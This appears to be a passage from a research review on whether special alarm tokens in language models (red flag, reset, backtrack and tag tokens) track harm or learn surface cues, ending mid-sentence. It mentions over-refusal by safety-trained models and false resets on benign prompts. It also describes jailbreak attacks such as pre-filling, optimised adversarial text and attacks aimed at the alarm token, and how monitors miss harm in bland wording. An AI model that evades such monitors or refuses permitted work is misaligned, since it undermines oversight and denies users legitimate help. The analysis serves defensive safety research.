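# Do alarm tokens in language models hold readable information about harm, or do they learn surface cues?

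## What an alarm token is and what it would mean to read harm from it

An alarm token is a special item in a language model's vocabulary that marks harmful text. Developers train a model to emit the token where its own answer turns harmful, or they insert it into training text beside passages labelled harmful. A company that runs a chatbot can use a second model to read every conversation, but this is slow and expensive. An alarm token is appealing largely because it would give a warning using computation that the first model does anyway. It is an open question whether the warning depends on harm itself or on the vocabulary and formatting that happened to accompany harm in the training examples.

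In *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025) trained models to produce a "red flag" token during harmful answers, then tracked the token's probability through a long chat. The operator can filter the token out so that users don't see it. The probability stays low while the assistant answers questions about why employees of the State Bar of California are planning a picket line and about a state climate law. When the user asks for bomb-making instructions and the assistant complies, the probability rises sharply within the reply. But that reply is also full of words like "bomb" and "explosive", and a system that had learned only a list of such words could produce much the same pattern.

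### From text to a probability

Software first cuts a text into tokens, usually fragments of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model holds a vector, called an embedding, for every entry in that vocabulary. *Llama 3 70B*, an open model from Meta, has about 128,000 entries, each with a vector of 8,192 numbers, according to *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms* (2026). Google's *Gemma 3 27B* has about 262,000 entries and shorter vectors.

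Some entries, called special tokens, stand for no written text and instead mark such things as the beginning or end of a document. Each has its own reserved number, and therefore its own vector, as PyTorch's *Fine-tuning Llama3 with Chat Data* explains. Chat models use several of them as template tokens, which show where each speaker's turn starts and stops. In the Llama 3 format, every prompt ends with the header that opens the assistant's turn, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. Many models also come with unused special tokens, and Xhonneux and colleagues took one of these for their red flag. Because an unused token doesn't appear in ordinary prose, its link to harm comes from the examples in its alarm training.

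The model turns embeddings into hidden states, computing one vector for each token position at each of its layers, of which a large model has dozens. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) sets out the steps. Each position starts with its token's embedding plus a vector that encodes its place in the sequence. In attention, the model then compares a "query" vector from the current position with a "key" vector from every position so far, converts the matches into weights that add up to one, and uses them to blend in information from those positions. A mask blocks later positions, so the hidden state at the fiftieth token can draw only on tokens 1 to 50. Any information it holds about a harmful continuation is therefore a forecast.

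At the last layer the model multiplies the hidden state by a matrix with one row per vocabulary entry. That gives every token a score z, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities for the next token:

p(token i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

At every position, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, so an alarm token has a probability even if the model never emits it. Before alarm training, that probability is unrelated to harm. Developers create the link by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples to make the outputs they want more probable.

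### Probes and monitors

There is another way to get a warning from hidden states, and it needs no new token. A probe is a small classifier trained on hidden states to predict a label such as harmful or benign. The simplest kind is linear. As Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, describes it, one picks a layer, records the vector h that the model computes there for each example, and fits an ordinary linear classifier, whose score is

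w · h + b

where w is a list of learned weights, one for each number in h, and b is an offset. The probe responds only to the part of h that lies along w. Anything else the hidden state contains, including perhaps a better signal of harm, leaves the score unchanged.

A probe becomes a monitor when it is given a threshold and run alongside the live model. A threshold on an alarm token's probability is also a monitor. Two measures of how well a monitor works are its false-positive rate and its AUC. The false-positive rate is the share of benign items it flags at the chosen threshold. The AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the probability that the detector scores a random harmful item above a random benign one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

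Building a probe also requires choosing a readout position, the token position whose hidden state the probe reads. Tsatsos averages over the last eight tokens of the prompt. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, produce a harm score at every token in both the user's request and the model's reply. An alarm token has to be judged against these methods, which read hidden states at ordinary words.

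### Three things a monitor might read

"Reading the alarm token" can mean several things, and evidence about one of them does not automatically carry over to the others.

A monitor can read the probability that the alarm token comes next. Xhonneux and colleagues do this with thresholds of one in a hundred or one in a thousand, depending on the model, so the alarm can go off even when the model is unlikely to emit the token. The probability is computed from the hidden state at the preceding position. The token's row in the final matrix acts much like the weights of a linear probe on that state, except that fine-tuning can adjust the rest of the model to suit it. Because softmax makes each token's probability depend on the scores of all the others, the alarm probability falls if an ordinary word's score rises while the alarm token's score stays the same, even though nothing about the harm has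 changed.

A monitor can instead read the hidden state at the token's own position, which exists only once the model has emitted the token or someone has inserted it. The token's embedding is the same in every text, so any information the state holds about a particular text must have come through attention to earlier positions. A model could assign accurate alarm probabilities and still store nothing useful at this position. If only harmful texts contain the token, a probe may separate them from harmless texts just by detecting the token, so a fair comparison puts the token in both.

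A monitor can also read a hidden state at a position added only for reading. *Speculative Probing* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2026) appends a few learned vectors to the end of a text, runs them through a small module that many recent models carry for drafting several tokens ahead, and passes the result to a classifier. It then discards the added positions, so no later text can attend to them. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) uses a template token instead. Partway through an answer, it temporarily inserts the header that normally opens the assistant's turn, and a probe reads the hidden state there. Such a position is available whether or not the model was about to raise an alarm. It also starts from the same input each time, whereas the hidden state at an ordinary word also carries the word itself. Like alarm tokens, the learned vectors were shaped by labelled examples, so any accidental regularity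 in those examples could have shaped them too.

### Two hypotheses and a mixed case

Even people find harm hard to define. Alfano and colleagues, who work on cyber security, treat writing a software patch as always harmless, deploying a worm as always harmful, and scanning a network as harmful only when the purpose is malicious. They also label stretches of a conversation separately, because a model may refuse a harmful request. During that refusal, an alarm that tracks the request should stay high, while one that tracks the answer should drop.

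Given a definition of harm and data labelled to match it, there are two hypotheses. One is that the hidden states contain a harm representation, meaning information that tracks whether content is harmful even when wording, topic and format change. The other is that the alarm token or probe has learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not after the data change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the term for decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions.

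The training data often fits both hypotheses equally well. Tsatsos points out that in most collections of harmful requests, the harmful and harmless examples use visibly different vocabularies. If every harmful example mentions weapons and every harmless one is about cooking, then "is this dangerous?" and "does this mention a weapon?" have the same answer for every example, and a model or probe could get a perfect score by answering either question. The hypotheses make different predictions only under distribution shift, when the data a model or probe is later used on differs from its training data.

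| What the monitor meets | If it reads a harm representation | If it reads a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful request in bland wording | The score stays high | The score falls |
| Harm on a topic absent from training | The score stays high | The score falls, unless familiar cues recur |
| Harmful content in an unfamiliar format | The score stays high | The score falls if the cue was in the format |
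| A harmless request with alarming words | The score stays low | The score rises |

In the last row's example, a standard one from the test suite *XSTest* (2023), someone asks how to "kill a Python process", which means stopping a program running on their own computer. This is a safety-adjacent benign prompt, harmless but worded like a harmful one. The suite pairs it with a question about killing a person, so the verb alone can't distinguish the two requests. *XSTest* proposes "lexical overfitting" as an explanation for models that refuse the harmless version, and an alarm token could go wrong in the same way.

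In a mixed case, the model's hidden states separate harmful from harmless content, but the alarm token's probability or the probe's output depends on a cue. From outside, this looks like a shortcut because the monitor fails the same tests. An experimenter can check by training a second probe on examples where the cue no longer predicts the label, then testing it on topics and formats absent from its training data. If the second probe succeeds, the hidden states contained the information but the original monitor relied on the cue, and a new readout may be enough to fix it. A failure is harder to interpret, because the hidden states may contain nothing about harm beyond the cue, or the experimenter may have picked the wrong layer or too simple a classifier. A single score can also combine a real harm signal with a keyword, so that errors appear only where the keyword outweighs the signal.

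Harding, whose criteria *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses, defines "representation" more strictly, requiring that the system use the information to perform its task. For a monitor, it is enough that the information is present and stable, even if the rest of the model doesn't use it. But a claim that the model itself uses information about harm in an alarm token's hidden state needs support from a causal test, in which an experimenter changes or swaps the hidden state and checks whether the model's output changes.

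### What an operator has at stake

Monitors of this general kind are already in use. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report that their work informed the deployment of misuse probes in the public versions of Gemini. They study cyber attacks, where harmful prompts closely resemble valuable requests from people defending their own systems.

When harm is rare, most of a monitor's flags can be wrong even if its false-positive rate is low. In a hypothetical set of 100,000 requests, 100 are harmful, and a monitor with a 1 percent false-positive rate catches 95 of them. It also flags 999 harmless requests, so more than nine in ten flags are wrong. If the monitor relied on a shortcut such as alarming words, these errors would fall mostly on people like security engineers, toxicologists and crime novelists, whose legitimate work is full of such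 words. A test on everyday traffic might barely reveal the problem because few everyday requests look like theirs.

The damage a false flag does also depends on what the flag triggers. In the streaming system of *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a single flag blocks the rest of the answer. The system averages the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens so that one stray spike does not end an answer. This works against noise, but it would work less well if the probe had learned to react to keywords, because a harmless answer about killing computer processes is likely to repeat "kill" every few lines.

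Missed harm is harder to notice. To save money, Kramár and colleagues also test a cascade in which a probe screens every request and passes only the uncertain ones to a larger model. Requests that score below the lower threshold are treated as harmless with no further check. If the probe has learned to detect alarming words, a dangerous request in bland language can score below that threshold and never reach the larger model, which might have recognised it.

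## Alarm tokens that the model emits

Developers can insert warning tags into training text, but an alarm is more useful to an operator if the model emits it while writing. To train a model to do this, developers have to decide which texts should contain the token and where. The model learns what the token means only from these placements, so they largely determine whether the token tracks harmful content, harmful requests or the model's own refusals.

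Xhonneux and colleagues trained their red flag token in three small open models: Llama 3.2 3B, a Mistral model and Microsoft's Phi-3.5. The results and settings below come from the July 2025 version of their paper, except where the text names an earlier one. The October 2025 version has a new title and abstract, and older copies with slightly different settings still circulate.

The harmful examples came from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. The researchers suppressed a model's tendency to refuse, then used it to generate 32 compliant answers to each request in HarmBench's training set. They also kept the original refusals. The harmless examples were 5,000 samples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. Vocabulary alone would probably separate most of the harmful examples from the harmless ones, which is the weakness Tsatsos finds in most such collections.

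### The red flag loss

For each harmful answer, the training program picks a random position i and inserts the red flag token there. It then adjusts the model to reduce a number called the loss, which has three parts:

L = α₁ · L_CE + α₂ · D_rf + α₃ · D_benign

L_CE = − Σ (j from k to i) log π(rf | x̂, pre(j))

D_rf = KL( π(post(i) | x̂, pre(i), rf) ‖ π₀(post(i) | x̂, pre(i)) )

D_benign = KL( π(y | x) ‖ π₀(y | x) )

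Here x̂ is a harmful request, pre(j) is the harmful answer before position j, and post(i) is the answer from position i onward. The pair x and y is a harmless request and its answer, and rf is the red flag token. The probabilities π come from the model during training, and π₀ from the original model, which stays fixed. The index k is the earliest position at which the model is trained to emit a flag. The weights α₁, α₂ and α₃ are 3, 1 and 8 for all three models, so training penalises departures from normal behaviour on harmless text most heavily.

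The cross-entropy term, L_CE, trains the model to emit the alarm token. At each position, it adds −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the token. This is 0 when p is 1, about 0.7 when p is 0.5 and about 6.9 when p is 0.001. The sum runs from position k to position i, so the model also has to predict the token at positions before i, even though the token appears only at i. Xhonneux and colleagues tried training on position i alone and got worse results.

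The other two terms use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P log(P/Q), which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. D_benign keeps the model close to its old behaviour in harmless conversations. Since the original model almost never predicts an unused special token, this term also penalizes false alarms. D_rf applies after a flag and trains the model to continue as the original would have without one. A harmful answer therefore continues unchanged, and the operator has to decide whether to stop it.

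The choice of k affects what the alarm means. If k is zero, the sum includes the position directly after the request, where the model has written nothing and only the request can be judged. Xhonneux and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the model judge the prompt "quite strongly" and also raises the token's probability in refusals. They also drew i from a geometric distribution, which favours early positions. They set k to 16 tokens for *Mistral* to counter the effect, but left it at zero for *Llama* and *Phi*. (An earlier version lists 16 for *Llama* too.) The token in *Llama* and *Phi* is therefore partly an alarm about the request, and it can go off even when the model refuses.

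The stated aim of a further training option is to force the model to store information about the harmful text in the red flag token's hidden state. In half of the training steps, an attention mask hides the request and the earlier part of the answer from every position after the token. The model must still match the continuation of the original model, which sees the full text. Information about the earlier text can therefore reach later positions only through the red flag token, much as "gist" tokens compress a long prompt into a few positions.

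If the mask works as intended, the hidden state at the token should contain much more information than it would after ordinary training. But the loss rewards any information that helps predict the next words, such as the topic, the style and the current position in a list of steps. Information about whether the text is harmful would help only a little. In the other half of the training steps, when the earlier text is visible, the model can match the original's continuation by ignoring the token. Neither the main experiments nor the appendices include a probe of the token's hidden state, so the study doesn't show what the mask achieved.

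### What the red flag token caught

The main test used 159 harmful prompts from HarmBench's test set and 159 harmless ones. Of the harmless prompts, 119 were random requests from a general chat collection and 40 imitated the phrasing of HarmBench. Those 40 come closest to harmless prompts on safety-related topics, but a single false alarm among them changes their false-alarm rate by 2.5 percentage points. The threshold for flagging a prompt was a probability of 0.001 for *Llama* and *Phi* and 0.01 for *Mistral*.

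The main measure, the defence success rate, counts a harmful prompt as handled if the model refuses or if the token's probability passes the threshold. It therefore includes refusals that the model would have made without the token. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful prompts, complies with the other ten, and flags five of those. Its score is 95 percent, although the token missed half of the harmful answers. Comparing the score with the original model's refusal rate helps, but only the detection rate among answers in which the model complied would show how well the token itself works.

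By this combined measure, Xhonneux and colleagues report nearly perfect defence in all three models against repeated sampling, where the attacker asks up to 16 times, and pre-filling, where the attacker supplies the start of a compliant answer. They also report very good results against an attack in which a second language model rewrites the request. Scores on standard knowledge and reasoning benchmarks stayed level with those of the original models. A comparison model trained against simulated attacks (adversarial training) lost 4 percent on the harmless prompts because it refused too often.

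Pre-filling is the most informative test of the token, because refusals explain so little of the outcome. On *Llama*, the adversarially trained model mostly failed to refuse after a compliant opening, while the red flag model did far better, so the flag must account for much of the difference. But a compliant opening tends to repeat the request ("here are the steps to build a bomb"), and the operator can check the alarm probability on those words too, so a token that had learned a list of dangerous words would also do well on this test.

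The researchers built a comparison model, based on *Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024), with the red flag only at the first position of the answer. It did slightly worse against every attack than the model with a variable flag position, and the gap was larger against attacks that use the model's weights. A token at the first position can depend only on the request, so the advantage of the variable position suggests that the flag also depends on the answer as the model generates it.

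The researchers tested longer conversations using 50 harmless chats of varying length and 50 harmful test prompts, placing a harmful prompt after several harmless turns. Training had included only single exchanges. The alarm probability did not decline as the conversations grew, up to about 2,000 tokens. This rules out one shortcut, in which the token is tied to the opening of a conversation. But the harmful prompts still came from HarmBench, so the test left their topics and wording largely unchanged.

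They also tried the alarm on a *Llama* model that an attacker had fine-tuned on about 100 harmful examples to remove its safety training. They had stored the red flag training as a LoRA module, a compact set of weight changes that can be added to a model later, and applied it after the attack. Detection remained good, although catching more harm still meant flagging more harmless prompts. The first-position version did poorly. An operator could adjust the red flag module's sensitivity by moving the threshold, which was impossible with adversarial training. Combining the two modules worked better than using either alone.

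Adding the module had little effect on the results of harmless fine-tuning. In the appendix to an earlier version, *Llama* scores 24.1 percent on a set of school maths problems before fine-tuning and 61.0 percent after. It scores 62.2 percent with the red flag module added and 59.4 percent with the module applied twice.

The clearest failures came when the attacker had the model's weights and ran an automated search for text that would make a compliant opening likely. The red flag model still did better than the original, but it gave many harmful answers. Xhonneux and colleagues conclude that such attacks circumvent the association between harmful output and the token. The model may lack a stable representation of harm, since the attacks worked even though the output was just as harmful as before. But tokens also compete for probability, so an attack that makes ordinary compliant words nearly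 certain lowers the alarm token's probability even if the hidden state still separates harm from harmlessness. A probe on the same hidden states could have distinguished the two explanations.

The researchers say that the link between the red flag token and harmfulness "relies on the data provided". Their results show that the token follows harmful requests and harmful answers, and that it works when the model does not refuse. They leave open whether the model would emit it for a harmful answer that uses bland language or covers a subject missing from HarmBench.

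### Tokens that discard or repair an answer

In an older design, the model acts on its own alarm. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024), work done at Meta, trained models to emit a reset token partway through an unsafe answer and then start again. The software deletes everything up to and including the token before the user sees the reply.

Their first training stage minimises, averaged over examples,

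− log p(reset, y⁺ | x, u) − log p(y⁺ | x)

where x is the request, u is the unsafe beginning of an answer and y⁺ is a safe answer. The first part rewards the model for producing the reset token and then the safe answer after an unsafe beginning. The second is ordinary training on safe answers. To find u, the researchers cut an unsafe answer at random points until *Llama Guard 2*, a separate safety classifier, judged the fragment unsafe. The token's notion of harm is therefore borrowed from that classifier, which also labelled the outputs in the safety tests. If *Llama Guard 2* had a blind spot, the token could inherit it and the tests would not reveal it.

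This stage alone had little effect. On 1,033 harmful test prompts, *Gemma 2 2B* reset in 2.4 percent of its answers and *Llama 3 8B* in 0.2 percent. The second stage used preference pairs, which train a model to make one text more likely than another. After it, the reset rates rose to 60.6 and 49.9 percent. Unsafe answers fell from 10.8 to 6.1 percent for *Gemma* and from 5.2 to 1.5 percent for *Llama*, compared with models that had the same two stages without resets. (The paper's abstract puts the *Llama* baseline at 6.1 percent, which does not match its results table.)

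The baseline *Llama* gave an unsafe answer to about one prompt in twenty, but the trained model reset on half of the prompts. Some of the extra resets may follow unsafe openings that the baseline would never have written. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless interpret the high reset rates as a sign of false positives, in which the model resets after a safe beginning. In one of their examples, a user requests a manifesto urging union workers to violence. The model writes "Sure," then resets, then asks the user to explain the request in a non-violent way. The word "Sure" is harmless, so in this case the token must have depended on the request and on the model having begun to comply.

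The preference pairs offer a partial explanation. To discourage needless resets, Zhang and colleagues paired a safe answer with a text that began safely, reset, and then turned unsafe. A model can learn to prefer the safe answer because the other text ends badly, without learning that the reset was a mistake. Pairing the safe answer with a text that resets between two safe answers would have isolated the mistake, but they mention this option without trying it. They found almost no resets on ordinary tasks such as writing and maths, but those tasks contain few alarming words, so the result is weak evidence about whether the model would reset on a question about killing a process.

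An operator can make resets rarer by subtracting a constant from the token's score before the softmax step. Subtracting 5 divides the odds of a reset by about 148 at every position. Without this change, the method added a second before the first useful word and reduced throughput by 12 percent on the harmful prompts. Subtracting 5 removed most of that slowdown and left safety about the same. Subtracting 20, which divides the odds by almost half a billion, only doubled the rate of unsafe answers. That would leave *Llama* with about 3 percent unsafe answers, still below its baseline. Either the reset token's probability was extremely close to 1 at some positions, or part of the safety gain came from the preference training rather than the token.

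This study, unlike the red flag study, reports how often the token appeared under attack. The table gives the share of attempts that ended in harmful output and the share that contained a reset. The last class of attack targeted the reset token.

| Class of attack | Model | Harmful output, baseline | Harmful output, with reset token | Attempts with a reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-filled opening | *Gemma* | 50.4% | 11.6% | 92.7% |
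| Pre-filled opening | *Llama* | 85.0% | 2.6% | 98.9% |
| Long prompts in a handwritten style | *Gemma* | 82.0% | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Long prompts in a handwritten style | *Llama* | 84.0% | 37.0% | 84.5% |
| Optimised text added to the prompt | *Gemma* | 77.0% | 32.0% | 53.0% |
| Optimised text added to the prompt | *Llama* | 62.5% | 16.5% | 69.0% |
| Optimised against the reset token | *Gemma* | 82.0% | 27.5% | 34.5% |
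| Optimised against the reset token | *Llama* | 73.0% | 21.0% | 36.5% |

The long handwritten-style prompts caused different failures in the two models. In Gemma, 60 percent of attempts ended in harmful output but only 23.5 percent contained a reset, so at least 36.5 percent produced harm without a reset. In Llama, the shares of attempts with harmful output and with a reset add up to 121.5 percent, so at least 21.5 percent contained a reset and still ended in a harmful second answer. An operator who used the reset token to block the reply, instead of letting the model try again, would have prevented the harmful output in those cases.

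Zhang and colleagues point out that these long prompts look nothing like the training data, which might explain why they work so well. They were also puzzled that optimised text beat pre-filling, since pre-filling guarantees the compliant opening that optimised text is only meant to elicit. They speculate that the strange-looking string itself takes the model outside its training distribution. If so, the reset token depends on how the prompt looks as well as on what the answer contains, as one would expect if shortcuts play some part.

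The reset token is also more closely tied to refusal than the red flag is. In every training example that rewards a reset, a safe answer follows the token, and for a harmful request that answer is often a refusal. The token's probability could rise because the text so far is unsafe or because the model is about to refuse, and we can't tell which from the reset rates.

*BSAFE* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained models to repair only the offending passage, because starting over is wasteful when a long and useful answer contains one offensive remark. After writing the passage, the model emits a backtrack token, repeats the passage word for word, emits a replace token and writes a safer version. It can then continue the answer. Each policy, such as toxicity or bias, can also have its own pair of tokens, which an operator can adjust independently. In the paper's example, a medical researcher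 needs to turn off a rule against medical information while leaving the others on.

The method fits the idea of a harm alarm better than resetting does, because it labels a particular passage, even if the user's question is innocent, and the model doesn't refuse. The model also has to copy out the passage it labels, so an auditor can see what triggered the token, whereas a reset or a red flag shows only where the alarm went off.

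*Gemma 2 27B*, a larger model, generated 128,000 questions for the training data, with answers that start well and then turn harmful, along with the replacements. The researchers tested four small *Gemma* and *Llama* models on answers whose harmful part had already begun, and used *Gemini 2.0* to judge the results. On the researchers' own 100 examples, ordinary instruction-tuned models continued unsafely in 52 to 69 percent of cases, compared with 6 to 9 percent for the models with backtracking. On 300 examples from a separate collection of harmful requests, the rates were 61 to 77 percent and 5 to 6.3 percent, respectively.

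The similar result on the separate collection is some evidence that the models learned more than the quirks of their training set. A single model wrote all the harmful passages in the training set, and if it tends to introduce offensive remarks with an abrupt change of tone, the backtrack token could have come to detect abrupt changes. The main results measure only whether the continuation was safe. They don't show how often the models backtracked unnecessarily or whether a racist remark triggers the token for racism. An operator would need to know both before treating the tokens as labels.

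### Tags at the end of an answer and refusals at the start

Two other designs from before 2025 fix the position of the token. Self-Guard, which Wang and colleagues described in a paper last revised in 2024, trains a model in two stages to end every answer with a tag that marks it as harmful or harmless. The model can draw on the whole answer when it writes the tag, so it doesn't have to predict harm. A refusal should get the harmless tag even if the request was harmful. In this respect Self-Guard is the closest of the group to a pure harm alarm. Its alarm also comes later than the others, and a user who watches the answer appear word by word has read it all before the tag arrives. Xhonneux and colleagues note that Self-Guard was tested only on a fixed set of hostile prompts, not on attacks that adapt to the defence.

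Self-Guard ends every answer with a tag, so a probe can read the hidden state just before the tag in both harmful and harmless texts. This makes it more practical to probe than a red flag, which the experimenter has to insert into harmless texts by hand.

In *Refusal Tokens*, the model begins each reply with one special token if it is going to refuse and another if it is going to respond. The tokens are meant to let developers adjust how readily the model refuses different kinds of question, because users want different refusal rates. These kinds include requests for instructions on illegal acts, ill-posed questions, and questions about events after the model's training data ends. A monitor that treated the refusal token as a harm alarm could therefore raise a false alarm when a user asks who won yesterday's football match. It could also miss an attack that persuades the model to help with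 something dangerous, because the model may well begin that reply with the respond token.

Harm and refusal usually occur together in chat models, so a token trained to signal one can easily end up signaling the other. There is some evidence that models represent the two separately. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* describes an experiment in which the model can answer only "No" or "Certainly", on a task designed so that the two signals should favor opposite answers. When the researchers shifted the model's hidden states along a direction associated with harmfulness, the model tended to answer "Certainly". Shifting them along a direction associated with refusal did not have that effect. A reader objected that saying "No" to a question is different from refusing to answer it, and the reply confirmed that "refusal" here means the rate of "No". The result is therefore narrower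 than the title suggests. The experiment also involved no alarm token, but if the two signals are separate, alarm training could attach a token to either.

Developers could find out what an alarm token tracks by measuring its probability when the model declines a harmful request and when it declines a harmless question that it can't answer. The probability should be high in both cases if the token tracks refusal, high only in the first if it tracks harmful requests, and low in both if it tracks harmful answers.

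## Warning tokens inserted into training data

Developers can insert warning tokens into the text a model learns from, instead of training the model to raise an alarm in its own answers. The model then learns to associate the token with whatever tends to accompany it. This can start in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict web text, so the token may appear in millions of documents. That is too much text to label by hand, so a classifier has to decide where the warnings go, and the model learns the classifier's mistakes as part of the token's meaning.

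### Good and bad sentences

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested an early form of the idea, called conditional training. They split 1.95 million documents into sentences and scored each one with Detoxify, a classifier for toxic comments. Before each sentence they placed a special token meaning good or bad, depending on the score. They then trained a small model with 124 million parameters to predict the whole sequence, including the tokens. When they started generation with the good token, the average toxicity of the output was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining.

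Detoxify both labelled the training text and graded the results, as Llama Guard 2 did for the reset token, so the tests could not reveal Detoxify's mistakes. The researchers also used the same two tokens for different purposes, such as marking whether a line of Python follows a style guide. The tokens have no inherent connection to harm, and their meaning depends on what the scoring software measures.

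Each token comes before its sentence, so its hidden state can hold only the inserted label and a prediction about that sentence. The probability the model assigns to the bad token just before a sentence is closer to an alarm. However, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) reports that in the toxicity experiment, the software set the probability of both tokens to zero during generation. Korbak and colleagues evaluated the text their models generated and how well the models learned standard language tasks, but they did not examine the tokens' hidden states.

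They also introduced the tokens late, after half or nine tenths of ordinary pretraining, and none of these models did as well as the one that had seen the tokens throughout. In one test, another language model searched for prompts that would elicit personal data. That model did as badly after ten rounds of searching as a late-trained model did after one. But the late-trained models had also seen much less labelled text, so timing may not fully explain the difference.

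### A tag scattered through unsafe text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web documents on a safety scale from 0 to 5 and inserted a special token, the harmfulness tag, at random positions in only the unsafe ones. The tags amount to 5 percent of a passage's length, or about 50 in a passage of 1,000 tokens. The models, which have 1.7 billion parameters, learned to predict the tag like any other token.

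Random placement stops a model from associating the tag with the opening of a document, but it creates two other patterns. After the first tag, the model can predict later ones without considering the content, because tags occur only in unsafe text. A long stretch without a tag is also strong evidence that a passage is safe. Each untagged token multiplies the odds that the passage is unsafe by roughly 0.95, so 100 of them divide the odds by about 170. If the content alone makes a passage 99 percent likely to be unsafe, a model that had learned these statistics exactly would give the tag a probability of about 5 percent at the start, but less than 2 percent after 100 untagged tokens. An operator who hid the tag and compared its probability with a fixed threshold might see that probability fall during a long harmful answer.

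*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes a format that avoids this problem. A small safety classifier labels every segment of the training text as safe or unsafe, and the label follows the segment. Safe and unsafe texts therefore both contain labels at regular intervals, so researchers can also probe comparable positions in each.

Safe Beam Search, the decoding method of Maini and colleagues, compares candidate continuations with each other instead of using a fixed threshold. At each step it extends several candidates, computes the probability that the tag would come next after each one, and discards the half with the highest values. From the rest, it keeps the candidates that the model finds most likely. If the tag's probability fades as the text gets longer, this would affect all candidates about equally, since they have the same length, and would leave their ranking largely intact. But the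 search always discards half of the candidates and keeps some of the rest, even when all of them are harmless or all are harmful. A tag can therefore work well for ranking and still be a poor monitor, because a monitor has to give harmless text a low score in absolute terms.

The main result is a fall in attack success, the share of harmful requests with which the model complies, from 38.8 to 8.4 percent. The researchers measured this after further fine-tuning on school maths problems, because even harmless fine-tuning can wear away safety training. Several measures contributed to the fall:

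| Training data and decoding | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus rewritten versions of unsafe text | 33.6% |
| The same plus dialogues that refuse harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The same plus texts that explain why things are harmful | 20.0% |
| The same plus the tag and Safe Beam Search | 8.4% |

Changes to the data account for 18.8 percentage points of the 30.4-point fall. The tag and the search together account for the other 11.6, or about 38 percent. The tag's own share may be smaller, because beam search favours likelier text than ordinary sampling does, and this could change how often a model complies. Running the same search without using the tag would separate the tag's effect from the search's.

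The researchers also tried tagging 3, 5 and 10 percent of positions, and attacks succeeded least often at 5 percent. They had hoped the tag would give the model distinct internal representations of safe and unsafe text, but their experiments measured the model's answers, not its representations.

In a follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, some of the same researchers (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) trained linear probes on 500 safe and 500 unsafe web texts, using the last layer's hidden state at the last token of each text. The probes had the highest AUC when the model had seen tagged text from the start of pretraining. Without tags, starting the other safety measures early improved the AUC only slightly. Tagging therefore seems to change how a model represents ordinary, untagged text. But the study did not probe the hidden state at the tag itself.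 The probes' labels also came from the scoring rubric the group used to identify unsafe text, so a model that had learned the rubric's quirks would do well on this test too.

### Tagging early and tagging late

Maini and colleagues argue that a link between token and harm is brittle if the model learns it only in fine-tuning. In their comparison, attack success after the maths fine-tuning was about 8 percent for the model with tags in pretraining and about 30 percent for a model that met the tag only in instruction tuning, the later stage that teaches a model to follow requests. (The first model also saw some tagged answers at that stage.)

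The second model, however, had standard pretraining, without the rewritten texts, refusals and explanations that had already lowered attack success to 20 percent without any tag. Compared with a model with similar pretraining data, early tagging lowered attack success from 20 to about 8 percent, and late tagging lowered it from 38.8 to about 30 percent. Early tagging still looks better, since it removed more than half of the remaining successful attacks, while late tagging removed less than a quarter. But most of the nearly fourfold difference between the two models could come from the first model's other pretraining data.

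Sam and colleagues kept the types of data fixed and introduced all the safety measures together, either at the start of pretraining or after 20 or 60 percent of it. With Safe Beam Search, which uses the tag, the earliest start gave the lowest attack success on ordinary harmful requests, even after the maths fine-tuning. Against automatically optimised text added to the prompt, the search worked better with the later starts. An earlier start also means more tagged text. The researchers argue that more safety data did not consistently make models safer, but this holds mainly for ordinary sampling. With Safe Beam Search, the earliest start usually worked best, so the amount of tagged text could explain the result.

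In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person moral reflections into about a tenth of the training documents, each after a special token. One model was trained on the reflections throughout pretraining and another only in the final stage. To control for quantity, both learned from exactly the same text. Early exposure gave better results on moral dilemmas, but late exposure was at least as good for resisting hostile prompts. When the researchers trained the models further on chemistry material, the attack success rate on one set of harmful requests rose from about 2 percent to between 20 and 60 percent, and early exposure gave no clear protection. Mixing in a small number of the earlier safety examples brought the rate back to about 2 percent.

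These reflections are not alarm tokens, and the final stage of pretraining is much longer than typical fine-tuning. The results still suggest that early training alone doesn't make a safety behaviour last, and that a developer can preserve it with little extra training by repeating some of the old examples. Repetition may not work for everything, since *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reports that it did not replace early exposure when the aim was to teach a specialist subject. A developer can also avoid the problem by adding the red flag token's separate module after fine-tuning.

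### A token that unlocks hazardous answers

A warning token can also control which knowledge a model uses. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) describes a method called Token Inoculation for fields such as virology, where dangerous and beneficial knowledge overlap so much that a model trained to refuse dangerous questions also tends to refuse harmless ones.

The researchers first score sentences from a collection of biology papers. They use one list of keywords for laboratory manipulation, including "plasmid" and "recombinant", and another for clinical medicine, including "patient" and "cohort". They sample 1,000 sentences that match each list and convert them into vectors with a general-purpose sentence encoder. If m is the average vector of the manipulation sentences and c that of the clinical ones, the hazard axis and the score of a sentence s are

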